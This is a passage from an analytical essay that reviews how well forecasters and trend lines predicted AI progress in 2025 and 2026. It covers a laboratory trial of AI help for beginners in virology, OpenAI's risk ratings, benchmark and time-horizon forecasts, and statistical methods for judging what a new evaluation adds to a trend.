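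Part of the difference is that a VCT question already identifies the problem, describes it in the right terms and lists the possible answers. A beginner in the lab has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask and recognise a bad reply. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can do this but beginners often can't, so a test written by experts may overstate how useful a model is to a beginner.

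Elicitation may also have been a problem, meaning that participants used the models poorly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a picture is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in on-screen tasks, where models working alone often beat the beginners using them. But in the laboratory, people who used AI more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check, so more practice might not have helped much.

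Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Like the forecasters, the second group overestimated how much AI would help. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks and found that bad advice contributed to the result. Many people had taken the result as proof that hands-on skill, or "tacit knowledge", was the real barrier. The paper looked at one core task's planning step, which participants could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group passed this step and 12 of them (21%) went on to complete the task, which made the hands-on part look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29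 had followed a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41%.

Even 41% may be too high for the group as a whole, since participants who planned correctly were perhaps also more careful workers. The reanalysis still changes what a forecaster should expect, because better models would have made little difference if physical skill had been the only barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warning biosecurity professionals not to rely on lack of laboratory experience as a protection.

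A written test is better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one. Developers used to cite scores below the experts' as reassurance, because a model that knows less than the experts probably can't replace them. That argument no longer works once models beat the experts, but a high score doesn't show that a beginner using the model can succeed. METR (2026), written by one of the trial's co-authors, recommends running laboratory trials about every six months to check what the written tests imply. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT. Speed is a harder problem than cost, because four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

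Laboratory trials can also understate how much a model could help someone, because they measure the model together with its users, who may improve or get better tools after the trial ends. METR therefore warns against treating a trial's result as an upper limit.

Developers have started to use evaluations that resemble research more closely. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI took 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate the chance that each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Because the results were unpublished, the model can't have memorised them. Another test measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, as Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Neither test involves a beginner in a physical laboratory, so neither can replace a repeat of the trial.

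The VCT is also still in use, though later scores may not be comparable with o3's 43.8%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions instead of 322, and tests its model only on the questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. A trend line from o3's score to a text-only score would connect results from two different sets of questions.

### Revised forecasts after the trial

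Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small given how surprising the result was, but the trial tested beginners with eight weeks of access to 2025 models, and the risk in 2028 also depends on skilled people and newer models.

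Respondents gave more weight to a possible future result. If a repeat of the study found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, their median risk estimate would be 0.7%. They did not expect this result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

The 2030 forecast of 11% looks low. It is a rise of 0.8 in log-odds from 5.2% over five years, while VCT scores rose by about half that amount in six months. Practical success may well improve more slowly than test scores, and this trial is the best evidence for this. But respondents made their forecasts before the reanalysis showed how many failures began with wrong advice. They may have overcorrected for overestimating the 2025 models and underestimated later ones.

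### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

Some forecasts are of a developer's own judgement rather than a score. Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. At the end of 2024, respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast whether each rating would rise by the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the median probabilities and outcomes.

| Risk area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
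|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Low to medium | 60% | Rose |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Rose |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Rose |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer |

The persuasion question has no answer because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

Respondents were on the right side of 50% in two of the three cases that count, but their probabilities were not informative. The three medians had a Brier score (the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome) of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A perfect score is 0. This is a harsh test, because three related questions about one company are little more than one piece of evidence. Still, the medians implied at most a 30% chance that all three ratings would rise.

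Forecasters' clearest miss was on the biological rating, partly because of how the rule was worded. A model could reach the high level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving people with basic training "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known one. Many respondents argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that AI would help non-experts much, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition.

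Epoch AI compares this with the Forecasting Research Institute's study, which it says showed that experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people. The comparison is too loose, because the study showed experts underestimating a score on a written test. In the laboratory trial, which measured help directly, the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help.

OpenAI's rating and the trial could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. GPT-5.2 came out after the trial and may have been more useful than the models the participants had. The trial was also too small to rule out a meaningful benefit. A developer can also assign a high rating as a precaution, before it knows whether a model meets the definition.

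A precautionary rating is weaker evidence than a score because it reflects how the developer weighs two possible mistakes. Protecting a harmless model costs some money and annoys some users, while failing to protect a dangerous one could be disastrous. A cautious company should therefore raise the rating while it still thinks the model is probably safe. If it does so whenever it sees at least a 20% chance that the model meets the definition, outsiders learn from a higher rating only that the company put the chance at 20% or more. If the company later lowered its threshold to 10%, the rating could rise without any improvement in the model.

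A model that barely crosses a risk threshold also gets the same rating as one far beyond it, so a forecaster can't use ratings to calculate a gap or fit a trend. Outsiders can rerun the VCT on any model they can access, but they have no way to reproduce a company's rating decision. The company can also change the risk categories, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

Ratings carry some information, because a higher rating brings more scrutiny and a company that raises one anyway probably has some reason for concern. A rating is more informative when the developer publishes the evidence behind it. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic had measured a notable benefit to novices in planning tasks related to biological weapons, which contributed to the stricter safety level for Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier studies of this kind had very small samples, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

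The choice of question can reverse the direction of a forecast's error. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological rating, which was too low because OpenAI did raise it. If the survey had asked whether AI would significantly increase beginners' success on the trial's main measure, the answer would have been no, and the same 30% would have been too high, though on the right side of 50%.

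## Why forecasts and trend lines missed

The table lists the main forecasts for 2025 and 2026 that gave a score, a time horizon or a date. A forecast or trend line counts as wrong if it missed by more than 0.75 in log-odds, or by more than one doubling for a time horizon. RE-Bench scores are treated as a share of an estimated maximum of 1.67. The cut-offs are arbitrary. With a cut-off of 0.5 in log-odds, the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld would also count as wrong.

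| Case | Forecast | Trend line | Result | Forecast error | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 40% | over 99% | 40.7% | Almost none | Only the line wrong |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (LEAP) | 31% | 32% to 77% | 40.7% | Slightly low | Depends on the line |
| FrontierMath, September 2026 (LEAP) | 39% | 39% to 98% | 94% | Far too low | Depends on the line |
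| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 0.73 or 1.4 | 1.13 | Almost none | Only the line wrong |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 87% | 80.9% | Slightly high | Both right |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 58% or 67% | 72.6% | Slightly low | Both right |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 66% | 82% | Too low | Both wrong |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% horizon (Donahue) | 2.7 hours | 1.6 hours | 3.1 hours | Slightly low | Both right |
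| Longest 80% horizon, end of 2026 (LEAP) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Not settled | Not settled |
| Longest 50% horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | 24 hours | just under 20 hours | about 40 hours, new tasks | Too low so far | Not settled |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 (LEAP) | 14% | none | at least 33% | Too low | People wrong, no line |
| AI matches the best virology team | after 2030 | none | April 2025 | Too late | People wrong, no line |
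| Beginners' laboratory success with AI | 27% | none | 5.2% | Too high | People wrong, no line |
| AI solves a famous mathematics problem | about 2054 | none | 2026 | Too late | People wrong, no line |

A trend line would clearly have helped forecasters in only one of these cases, FrontierMath in September 2026, and only if they had chosen a line that included the jump when reasoning models arrived. Most of the worst misses came where there was no trend line, so forecasters had to guess both what AI could already do and how fast it was improving.

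### Outdated starting points

A forecast combines a starting level with an expected rate of growth, and on a log scale the errors in the two add up. Revenue is one example. The AI Digest survey also asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, a miss of 0.93 doublings.

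The survey gave respondents a baseline revenue of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The old baseline accounts for about half of the miss (0.45 doublings). Respondents also expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Some may have misread the question and forecast a full year's revenue instead of the annualised rate, but only two of the 33 who explained their reasoning clearly did this.

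The newest published score can be out of date, as it was when LEAP's panel made its forecasts before METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubles every four months, a two-month delay makes the baseline half a doubling too low. The delay affects a trend line less, because the line predicts a level for a given date and does not simply start from the last published score.

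### Linear thinking and fading speed-ups

People often forecast scores by adding percentage points when they should add log-odds. Suppose a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year. Someone who expects another five points every year predicts 30% four years later, while a constant rise in log-odds gives 69%. Near the top of the scale, adding points overestimates the next score instead. After a rise from 80% to 90%, another ten points would mean 100%, but the same rise in log-odds gives 95%.

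The 2025 results loosely fit this pattern. Forecasts were too low for Cybench and OSWorld, which started at 35% and 24.5%, and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which started above 60%. But SWE-bench Verified was the only one of these benchmarks that started high, and its displayed baseline was also wrong. The best direct evidence is that Todd admitted making this mistake.

Todd's other mistake was to forecast halfway between the old pace of progress and the faster one since 2024. This is a reasonable default because an unusually fast period is often partly luck, but the error grows every year if the faster pace continues. Doubling every seven months is 1.71 doublings a year and doubling every four months is 3, so the halfway forecast is 2.36. That is 0.64 doublings too low after one year and 1.3 too low after two. The growing error helps explain why LEAP's forecasts for 2025 held up much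 better than its later ones. Todd also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up again. Todd corrected for both mistakes at the end of 2025 and reports forecasting more accurately since then.

Forecasters can also overreact to a recent jump in scores. According to Epoch AI, the median AI Digest forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 points too low before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10 points too high afterwards. The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed the survey had made a similar mistake in May 2025, expecting scores to pass 50% comfortably by the end of the year. The researcher had thought even 75% was reasonable, because about three-quarters of the problems are below research level. But the difficulty labels did not reliably predict which problems models could solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

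### Inputs that the trend line leaves out

A trend line fitted to scores by release date averages the effects of everything developers changed in the past. It stays accurate only if new improvements add about as much as the old ones did. Reasoning training broke this pattern on FrontierMath, where scores rose more than tenfold within months.

The computing power a model uses on each answer causes similar problems for forecasts. GPT-5.3 Codex's cyber time horizon more than tripled with five times as many tokens. Pimpale and colleagues did not account for this in their forecasts, and they limited their own simple agent to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Their forecasts were too low for Cybench but too high for SWE-bench Verified, so leaving out an input does not always push a forecast in the expected direction.

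A larger model could also score above a trend line fitted to smaller ones. The AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. If so, the 2025 trend mostly reflects other improvements, and extending it would miss the extra gain from a much larger run. The estimate is very uncertain because companies reveal little about their training.

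A forecast can include the right input and still miss because it gets that input's growth wrong. A comment on the AI Futures Project's review quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on "bio anchors", an older attempt to predict AI progress from computing power. According to Alexander, Cotra and another forecaster, Davidson, came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. They did badly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year, much faster than they had assumed.

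### Reporting, ceilings and noise

The best published score on a benchmark depends partly on what developers choose to publish. Many respondents thought companies would hide high Cybench scores, which probably made their forecasts too low. Some gave a similar reason for doubting that OpenAI would raise its biological risk rating. Epoch AI thinks this explains only a small part of the error in the biological risk forecast, because the same incentive applied to the cyber security and autonomy ratings, which the median respondent correctly expected to rise.

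Faulty test questions hold scores down, which can make a good forecast look too high. Correcting the questions can then raise scores and exaggerate how far a forecast fell short, as it did for LEAP's experts on FrontierMath.

Measurement error also tends to raise the answers to questions about record scores. Suppose five models have the same true time horizon, and METR's usual error, a factor of two in each direction, is a 95% interval. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five estimates will be about 50% above the true horizon on average. The real effect is smaller because METR tests all the models on the same tasks, so their estimates share some of the error.

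A trend line through past records contains the same upward error, which would not change the slope if it were constant. But METR's confidence intervals have widened as models became too capable for its tasks to measure well, so luck is more likely to have contributed to recent records than to those of 2024.

### Which groups came closest

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that developments these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

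Todd's own record was mixed. Todd considers about three of the predictions for the end of 2026 in a March 2025 article on track, and three or four too low. Todd later made forecasts as a member of LEAP's panel. Three results fell within Todd's intervals, but the forecasts for the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. Todd predicted that METR's 80% horizon would reach about 6 hours by the end of 2026, while most panellists expected about 3. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected only $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, which the two companies passed by July.

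The verdict on company leaders is generous, because 18 months is three times as long as six. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches a much harsher one. This small website records prominent public predictions. It had settled five by September 2026, and only one was right. Three of the four misses came from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

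Todd's view differs from the website's partly because they use different standards for a good forecast. A prediction that comes true a year late can still be useful to someone who expected the event to take a decade, but it counts as wrong when scored against a deadline. The website also selects the most prominent claims, which are probably bolder than a typical company forecast.

Todd's ranking of superforecasters below experts does not hold consistently either. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than experts did to AI achievements that later happened. But LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to reach an 8-hour horizon at 80% success in 2028, while its experts expected this in 2030, and superforecasters were the most accurate group on success rates in the laboratory trial. Across all 38 settled questions from the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research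 Institute found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields differed only slightly in accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

### Predictions outside benchmarks

Cotra's predictions for 2026 also covered everyday and creative tasks, so they partly test whether the surprises were limited to benchmarks. In each of five categories, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives Cotra's verdicts as of 13 August.

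| Category | 80% chance | Verdict | 20% chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film of festival quality | Not met |
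| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make a high-quality ten-hour text game | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Unclear |

Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. Progress was far ahead of expectations in mathematics, a little ahead in games, and roughly on track in logistics and video.

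The number of tasks completed does not show a clear speed-up. The probabilities add up to five tasks by the end of the year, so an even pace would mean about three by mid-August. By then AI had clearly completed two, or four if the visual novel and the mathematics paper count. The estimate of 30% to 50% therefore depends on Cotra's judgement of how early each task was completed and how close AI was to completing the others.

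Several predictions were also hard to judge. AI systems had produced checked solutions to more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but readers doubted that the systems could write the papers without help. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and considered the prediction beaten "in spirit". AI seemed to have all the skills needed for the birthday party, but nobody had documented a complete example. Cotra relied heavily on two AI models to gather the evidence, and they gave different answers about the party.

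Cotra chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make tasks easier for AI, so the predictions are a weaker test of practical work than they first appear. The wedding is closer to an ordinary project because it involves months of negotiation and coordinating many people, and AI was far from completing it.

### Whether forecasters expect too little

The forecasts that people write about are not a random sample. Someone whose prediction failed badly has a reason to publish a review, and readers remember a large miss better than a forecast that was off by a point. Cotra's and Todd's reviews both have "underestimated" in the title. A fair test of bias needs questions chosen before the results were known.

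The AI Digest survey meets this condition. Of its seven numerical forecasts, three were too low (Cybench, OSWorld and revenue), two were too high (SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology) and two were almost exactly right. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result, compared with only 58% for revenue.

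The largest direct test, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), examined 69 settled Metaculus questions about AI that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. For each question, Prieto found the percentile at which the result fell in the crowd's forecast. If forecasters are unbiased and judge their uncertainty correctly, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. Over all the questions, Prieto could not detect any departure from this.

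Although the forecasters underestimated benchmark progress, they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When they were too optimistic, they tended to be badly wrong, and the result fell below the 10th percentile of their forecasts more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

Prieto's result is evidence against the idea that forecasters generally expect AI progress to be slower than it is, but it supports that idea for benchmarks. The result is limited because some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers used mostly for other kinds of science, and the number of papers over a few months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT or soon after it, so they provide little evidence about the years since.

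Older evidence is mixed. An analysis of 64 settled Metaculus questions in 2021, which Prieto cites, found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 352 AI researchers' predictions for 32 milestones, made about six years before ChatGPT. It judged the overall record "just right", even though ChatGPT had surprised the media.

The form of a question also affects which errors forecasters can make. A forecast of a score can be too high or too low, but a prediction that something will happen by a certain date usually fails because it doesn't happen in time, so a record of such predictions will show mostly excessive optimism. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions of events for the following year and grades all of them. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct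 and 23 as wrong. These grades can't show whether its writers would have underestimated benchmark scores.

The forecasters who gave low probabilities to AI's successes in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about climate technology, so they don't underestimate technology in general. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less than it did. This may be because they expected AI and climate technology to progress at more similar rates than they did.

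Forecasters with bold expectations about AI have often predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI 2027 scenario overestimated progress in 2025, although Todd estimates that later progress ran at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, which makes the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts. It was far less accurate about the length of real work tasks AI could complete. Naam calculates that its time horizons at 80% success were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap comes from comparing coding tasks with messier work.

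Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, has suggested that models become impressive as quickly as optimists expect but useful only as quickly as sceptics expect. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. The laboratory trial also supports it, because the models' knowledge helped beginners much less than forecasters expected. Revenue is a strong exception, though, because companies paid almost twice as much for AI as a panel of AI enthusiasts had expected, and they probably would not have paid that much for systems that were only good at tests.

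### One error counted many times

Many of the misses have the same cause. If developers find a better way to train models, scores in mathematics, coding and cyber security can all rise together. Someone who did not expect the improvement will then be wrong about all three. Statisticians have a formula for how much independent evidence there is in n errors with the same correlation, ρ, between each pair:

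effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If forecasting errors have a correlation of 0.8, ten misses provide only as much evidence as 1.2 independent misses. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much as 1.8. The actual correlation is unknown. The 80% figure that Pimpale and colleagues cite for PC-1 describes differences between models, and forecasting errors may be less closely correlated.

The AI Digest results suggest that errors on different benchmarks are less closely related over one year. The same respondents were too low on Cybench, too high on SWE-bench Verified and right on FrontierMath. Over one year, a wrong baseline or a change to the test can easily cause a larger error than a wrong belief about the general pace of progress. But the error from a wrong pace grows each year, while the error from a wrong baseline stays the same. Forecasts for several years ahead should therefore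 tend to fail together, as the long-range forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro did.

By this reasoning, the 2025 forecasts that were too low on mathematics, coding and time horizons are best counted as one large error, because forecasters expected the faster progress since 2024 to fade. Respondents to the virology forecast made another error, because they were wrong about what AI could already do. The laboratory forecasts were too high, for a different reason.

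Repeated reporting can further inflate the count of missed forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute published the 2022 tournament's misses on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in September 2025, and cited them again when it presented LEAP's low forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro. The same post reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on that test by 2030. The median of 33%, which GPT-5.2 reached almost at once, is more striking, but it doesn't show how widely the panel disagreed.

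## What an evaluation adds to the trend line

Extending a trend line takes little time or money, while a serious evaluation can take months and cost over a million dollars. Evaluations have other uses, such as helping a developer decide whether to release a model, but they help a forecaster only if adding the new result to the trend line predicts later outcomes better than the trend line alone.

A result can be surprising without improving the next forecast. If luck put a model far above the trend line, a forecaster who adjusts the forecast towards its score will do worse on the next model. A result exactly on the line can still help by giving the forecaster good reason to trust the line more.

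### A test of added predictive value

To find out, a researcher would make two forecasts of the same later outcome. One would use only the results published before some date, and the other would also use the new evaluation. The researcher would then wait for the outcome, compare the errors and repeat this for many models:

added value = average error of the line alone − average error of the line plus the new result

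The outcome has to be something other than the new score, such as the next model's score. The researcher also has to fix the trend line before seeing the result, because afterward they could choose past data that agree with it. The error should reflect the whole probability distribution, since a result can change a forecaster's uncertainty without moving the median. More data may not reduce that uncertainty. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of results should, on average, narrow its forecast of when coding will be automated, but could easily widen it if the date came to look more distant.

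No published study appears to have run this test on frontier models. Pimpale and colleagues came closest with a backtest that predicted a model's benchmark scores from one other fact about it. They fitted curves to older models and tested them on newer ones.

| Known about the model | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Release date | 14.6 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 |
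| PC-1, from its other benchmark scores | 6.8 |

Knowing a model's other scores cut the prediction error by more than half compared with knowing only its release date. But this comparison overstates the benefit of evaluations, because many of the 38 models it covers were well behind the best of their time, and a release date is a poor guide to how good a weak model is. The backtest also predicted each model's performance using scores from that same model, so it doesn't show that today's evaluations help to predict next year's models.

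Expert panels could provide better evidence. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its LEAP panel to update their answers to a question from the first survey, in summer 2025. Many evaluation results came out in between, so nobody can attribute a change in the answers to any one of them. Showing a new result to a random half of the panel would solve this. The survey about the laboratory trial came close, because 65 respondents answered again after learning the result. But it had no comparison group, and most of the outcomes they forecast are still in the future.

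### Level, slope, domain and real effects

An evaluation can improve a forecast in four ways. It can correct the forecaster's estimate of what AI can do now (the level) or of how fast AI is improving (the slope). It can also show that a model is better in one field than its general capability suggests, or how test scores relate to effects outside the test.

Confusing a score's level with its rate of change can make a forecast worse. FrontierMath scores were about 1% in June 2024 and 2% in November. The AI Digest survey's organisers put o3's December score at 24%. The table shows three ways to predict the score at the end of 2025, which was 40.7%.

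| Method | Prediction | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the line from before o3 | 11% | 1.7 too low |
| Start from o3's score, keep the old slope | 62% | 0.9 too high |
| Redraw the line through o3's score | over 99% | about 6 too high |

Treating the o3 result as a new level for the trend line helped a forecaster, but treating it as a new slope was badly misleading. This is a single case with slopes based on very few points, but it shows why a test of what an evaluation adds to the trend line has to specify how forecasters use the result, as well as whether they saw it.

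Even the level of capability an evaluation measures is usually only a lower bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the software weaknesses of one kind in a cyber security benchmark. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. A forecaster who relied on the 5% would have started far too low, and might later have mistaken the gains from better software and repeated attempts for rapid progress in the models.

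A single evaluation result is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving, but it can change the expected pace indirectly by correcting estimates of current capability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI was further along than its author had expected, and more useful at a given level of capability. The author therefore also expected faster progress that year. This makes sense if useful AI speeds up AI research, but the score alone doesn't show that it does.

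The same article estimates that AI's 50% time horizon on large software tasks that are easy and cheap to check was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. The two factors differ by 2.3 doublings, which is more than most disagreements about METR's own trend. Extrapolating METR's line could not have revealed this, because the line contains no information about other kinds of task.

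The link to real effects is the hardest to establish. Redwood Research estimated that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was a third to a half of METR's figure, and saw no sign that the gap was growing quickly. Naam found gaps of 33 and 41 times, and argues that they are growing. Some of the difference between these results could come from converting index scores into horizons. Both comparisons suggest that forecasters should discount METR's horizon when predicting ordinary work, but they differ by a factor of more than ten on how much.

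This gap may depend on how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Scores on checkable tasks could then keep rising on trend while models improve more slowly at work that depends on judgement, and only an evaluation of such work would show this.

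### A worked update from Claude Opus 4.6

The jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 looked like strong evidence of faster progress. METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4.9 hours. Opus 4.6, released 2.4 months later, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, an increase of 1.29 doublings. Suppose a forecaster is deciding whether the true doubling time is seven months or four.

- A seven-month doubling time predicts a rise of 2.4 / 7 = 0.34 doublings, to 6.2 hours. The result is 0.95 doublings above that.
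- A four-month doubling time predicts a rise of 2.4 / 4 = 0.60 doublings, to 7.4 hours. The result is 0.69 doublings above that.

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is 3.64 doublings wide. If the error follows a normal distribution, the interval is about 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is 0.93 doublings. The likelihood ratio shows how much more probable the result is at one doubling time than at the other:

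ratio = exp((0.95² − 0.69²) / (2 × 0.93²)) ≈ 1.3

A forecaster who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the four-month rate a probability of about 56%.

The calculation makes several simplifications, and correcting for them does not make one result decisive. It treats the 4.9 hours as exact, although the interval for that estimate was 3 to 12 hours. Including this error lowers the ratio to about 1.2, assuming it is independent of the error for Opus 4.6. The calculation also treats the interval as symmetrical, although it extends much further up than down. Both predictions are below 12 hours, so the lower side matters more, and using only that side raises the ratio to about 1.8. Real models also scatter around any trend line, which further weakens the evidence.

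A tighter measurement would change the ratio considerably.

| Standard deviation of the error | Ratio in favour of four months |
|---|---|
| 0.93 doublings | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.5 doublings | 2.3 to 1 |
| 0.25 doublings | 29 to 1 |

The last figure is misleading, however. With an error that small, 12 hours would be nearly three standard deviations above even the four-month prediction, so the forecaster should conclude that Opus 4.6 was ahead of both lines. If the same precise test had given 7.4 hours, exactly on the four-month line, the ratio would have been only 1.7 to 1. That is because the two lines are only a quarter of a doubling apart after 2.4 months, and better measurement can't widen that gap.

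Waiting helps more, because after a year the predictions are 1.29 doublings apart. A result on the four-month line, with an error of 0.5 doublings, would then favour that line by 27 to 1.

The Opus 4.6 result was more informative about the level of the trend than about its growth rate. Suppose the forecaster expected 6.8 hours, midway between the two predictions on a log scale, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The result should move that estimate 22% of the way towards 12 hours, to about 7.7 hours. This raises the forecast for the end of 2026 by about 14%, while the small change in the odds on the two growth rates raises it by about 5%.

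Much better evidence on the slope was available before Opus 4.6 came out. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had an interval of 107 to 161 days, which includes four months and excludes seven. That estimate was based on a series of models, so one more noisy result could hardly improve it. *METR Time Horizons* had already estimated recent growth at about ten times a year, compared with about three times a year before 2024.

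### One general factor or many

Models' scores on different evaluations move closely together, which gives some reason to doubt that new evaluations add much. One common factor, PC-1, explains about 80% of the variation between models, so a forecaster who knows a model's general capability should be able to roughly predict its results on most further tests.

Results can still surprise forecasters when a common factor explains 80% of the variance in scores, because the typical prediction error is √0.2, or 45%, of the original spread. The 80% figure also comes from a mix of strong and weak models, while forecasters usually care about the strongest. If the best models differed only a third as much in general capability as the whole group, and the rest of the variation stayed the same, the common factor would explain only about 31% of the variance in their scores.

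Sceptics can reply that these remaining differences are partly noise, caused by small tests, faulty questions and differences in elicitation. A forecaster who treats every departure from the common factor as a real strength will often be wrong. But measuring the common factor requires evaluations, so the argument is best read as a case against running one more similar test.

The cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview clearly improved on a trend line based on dates, but they provide little evidence that the model was better at cyber security than its general capability would suggest. The model was seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, with an interval of 3 to 13 months. It was also about six and a half months ahead on METR's 80% time horizon, and its jump on Anthropic's general index equalled about six months of normal progress. Both figures are well within the cyber estimate's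 interval.

Defenders of specialised tests can still argue that a forecaster can't infer from general capability which cyber tasks a model has begun to complete. A seven-month lead could mean slightly better scores on exercises that were already easy, or the first complete takeover of a simulated network. Government agencies and companies need to know which happened, even if both follow from the same general improvement.

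The virology test helped in a different way, by correcting a panel's belief that AI would not match a top team until after 2030, though models were already close. A careful forecaster might have suspected this from general science benchmarks, but most of the panel did not. Correcting one belief can still leave another error in place. A different panel later expected AI to help beginners in the laboratory far more than it did. Only the laboratory trial tested whether scores on the written test translated into practical help.

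On this evidence, another test adds most when it measures something that no index covers, as the laboratory trial and METR's recent tests of research judgement did. General scores would not have predicted the results of either. A test adds least when it resembles existing tests and the forecaster already has a recent index score.

### Whether Mythos Preview's lead lasted

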